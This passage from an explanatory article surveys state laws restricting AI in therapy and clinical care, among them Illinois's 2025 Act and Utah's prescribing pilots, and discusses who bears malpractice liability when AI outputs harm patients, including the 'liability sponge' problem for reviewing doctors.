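Illinois took the strictest approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and companies may not offer it through AI alone. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with limits, to support the therapy they provide. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

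The Act also forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. A therapist in Illinois therefore can't use a mood tracker's inference even if she intends to check it, while a wellness app that doesn't claim to offer therapy may still show a similar inference to the client. A rule meant to keep a professional in charge could therefore leave the client to interpret the output without a professional's help.

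Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed health professional. Utah's HB 452 instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and protects users' personal information, according to *About the Initiative* from Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative.

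By November 2026, about 40 states had passed laws on how providers may use AI in clinical care, by Holland & Knight's count. Banning automated therapy protects people from bad versions of it, but will leave some of them with no therapy, since none of these laws increases the number of therapists. The laws are also hard to apply when someone tells a general chatbot about her week.

### Who is liable

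Malpractice law usually asks whether a clinician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor can be at fault for following a wrong output or for rejecting a correct one without good reason. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence or for its own, such as buying an untested model or giving staff no time to check it. A developer can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings.

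US courts have hardly begun to apply these principles to AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled who is responsible for an AI's mistakes, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which should make it easier to claim against a developer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

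Giorgetti and colleagues describe how responsibility can fall on the wrong party. A clinic buys a system that outperforms its doctors and makes them "controllers" who only review its outputs. Since reviewing is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors then have so little time that they accept almost every output. When a wrong output harms a patient, a doctor has signed it, although the developer built the model and the clinic set the workload.

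They borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a doctor, similar to the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warn about. A court can divide the damages between all three parties, but the doctor's share can be out of proportion to the control the doctor had. Requiring the doctor to review gives them a duty but not the time, training or data needed to fulfil it.

In one of Utah's pilots, each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, even once the AI sends them out without prior review. Under the agreement for another pilot, Doctronic, the state won't discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no contact with the patient. The agreement protects the clinician's licence but leaves patients free to sue, so a named prescriber could face a claim over a decision made by someone else's software.

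Removing the clinician doesn't by itself make the company responsible. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal would have had no doctor to hold responsible, and the company had disclaimed a doctor's duties. In the May memorandum, state officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides list changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

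The best argument for requiring review even when it catches few errors is that it guarantees the patient an identifiable, insured person to hold responsible. But insurance and a clear contract can provide that accountability without asking a doctor to sign 200 outputs a day. The developer could answer for the model's stated accuracy, the hospital for choosing the system and staffing the review, and the clinician for errors that a competent colleague would have caught in the time available. If the hospital allowed only 20 seconds per review, the clinician would be responsible for few errors.

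Utah is also studying whether to license AI systems much as it licenses physicians, with a supervised "digital residency" followed by continuing enforcement. The state could then suspend a system that performed badly, to protect future patients. Suspension wouldn't compensate patients the system had already harmed, so the licence would have to come with compulsory insurance.
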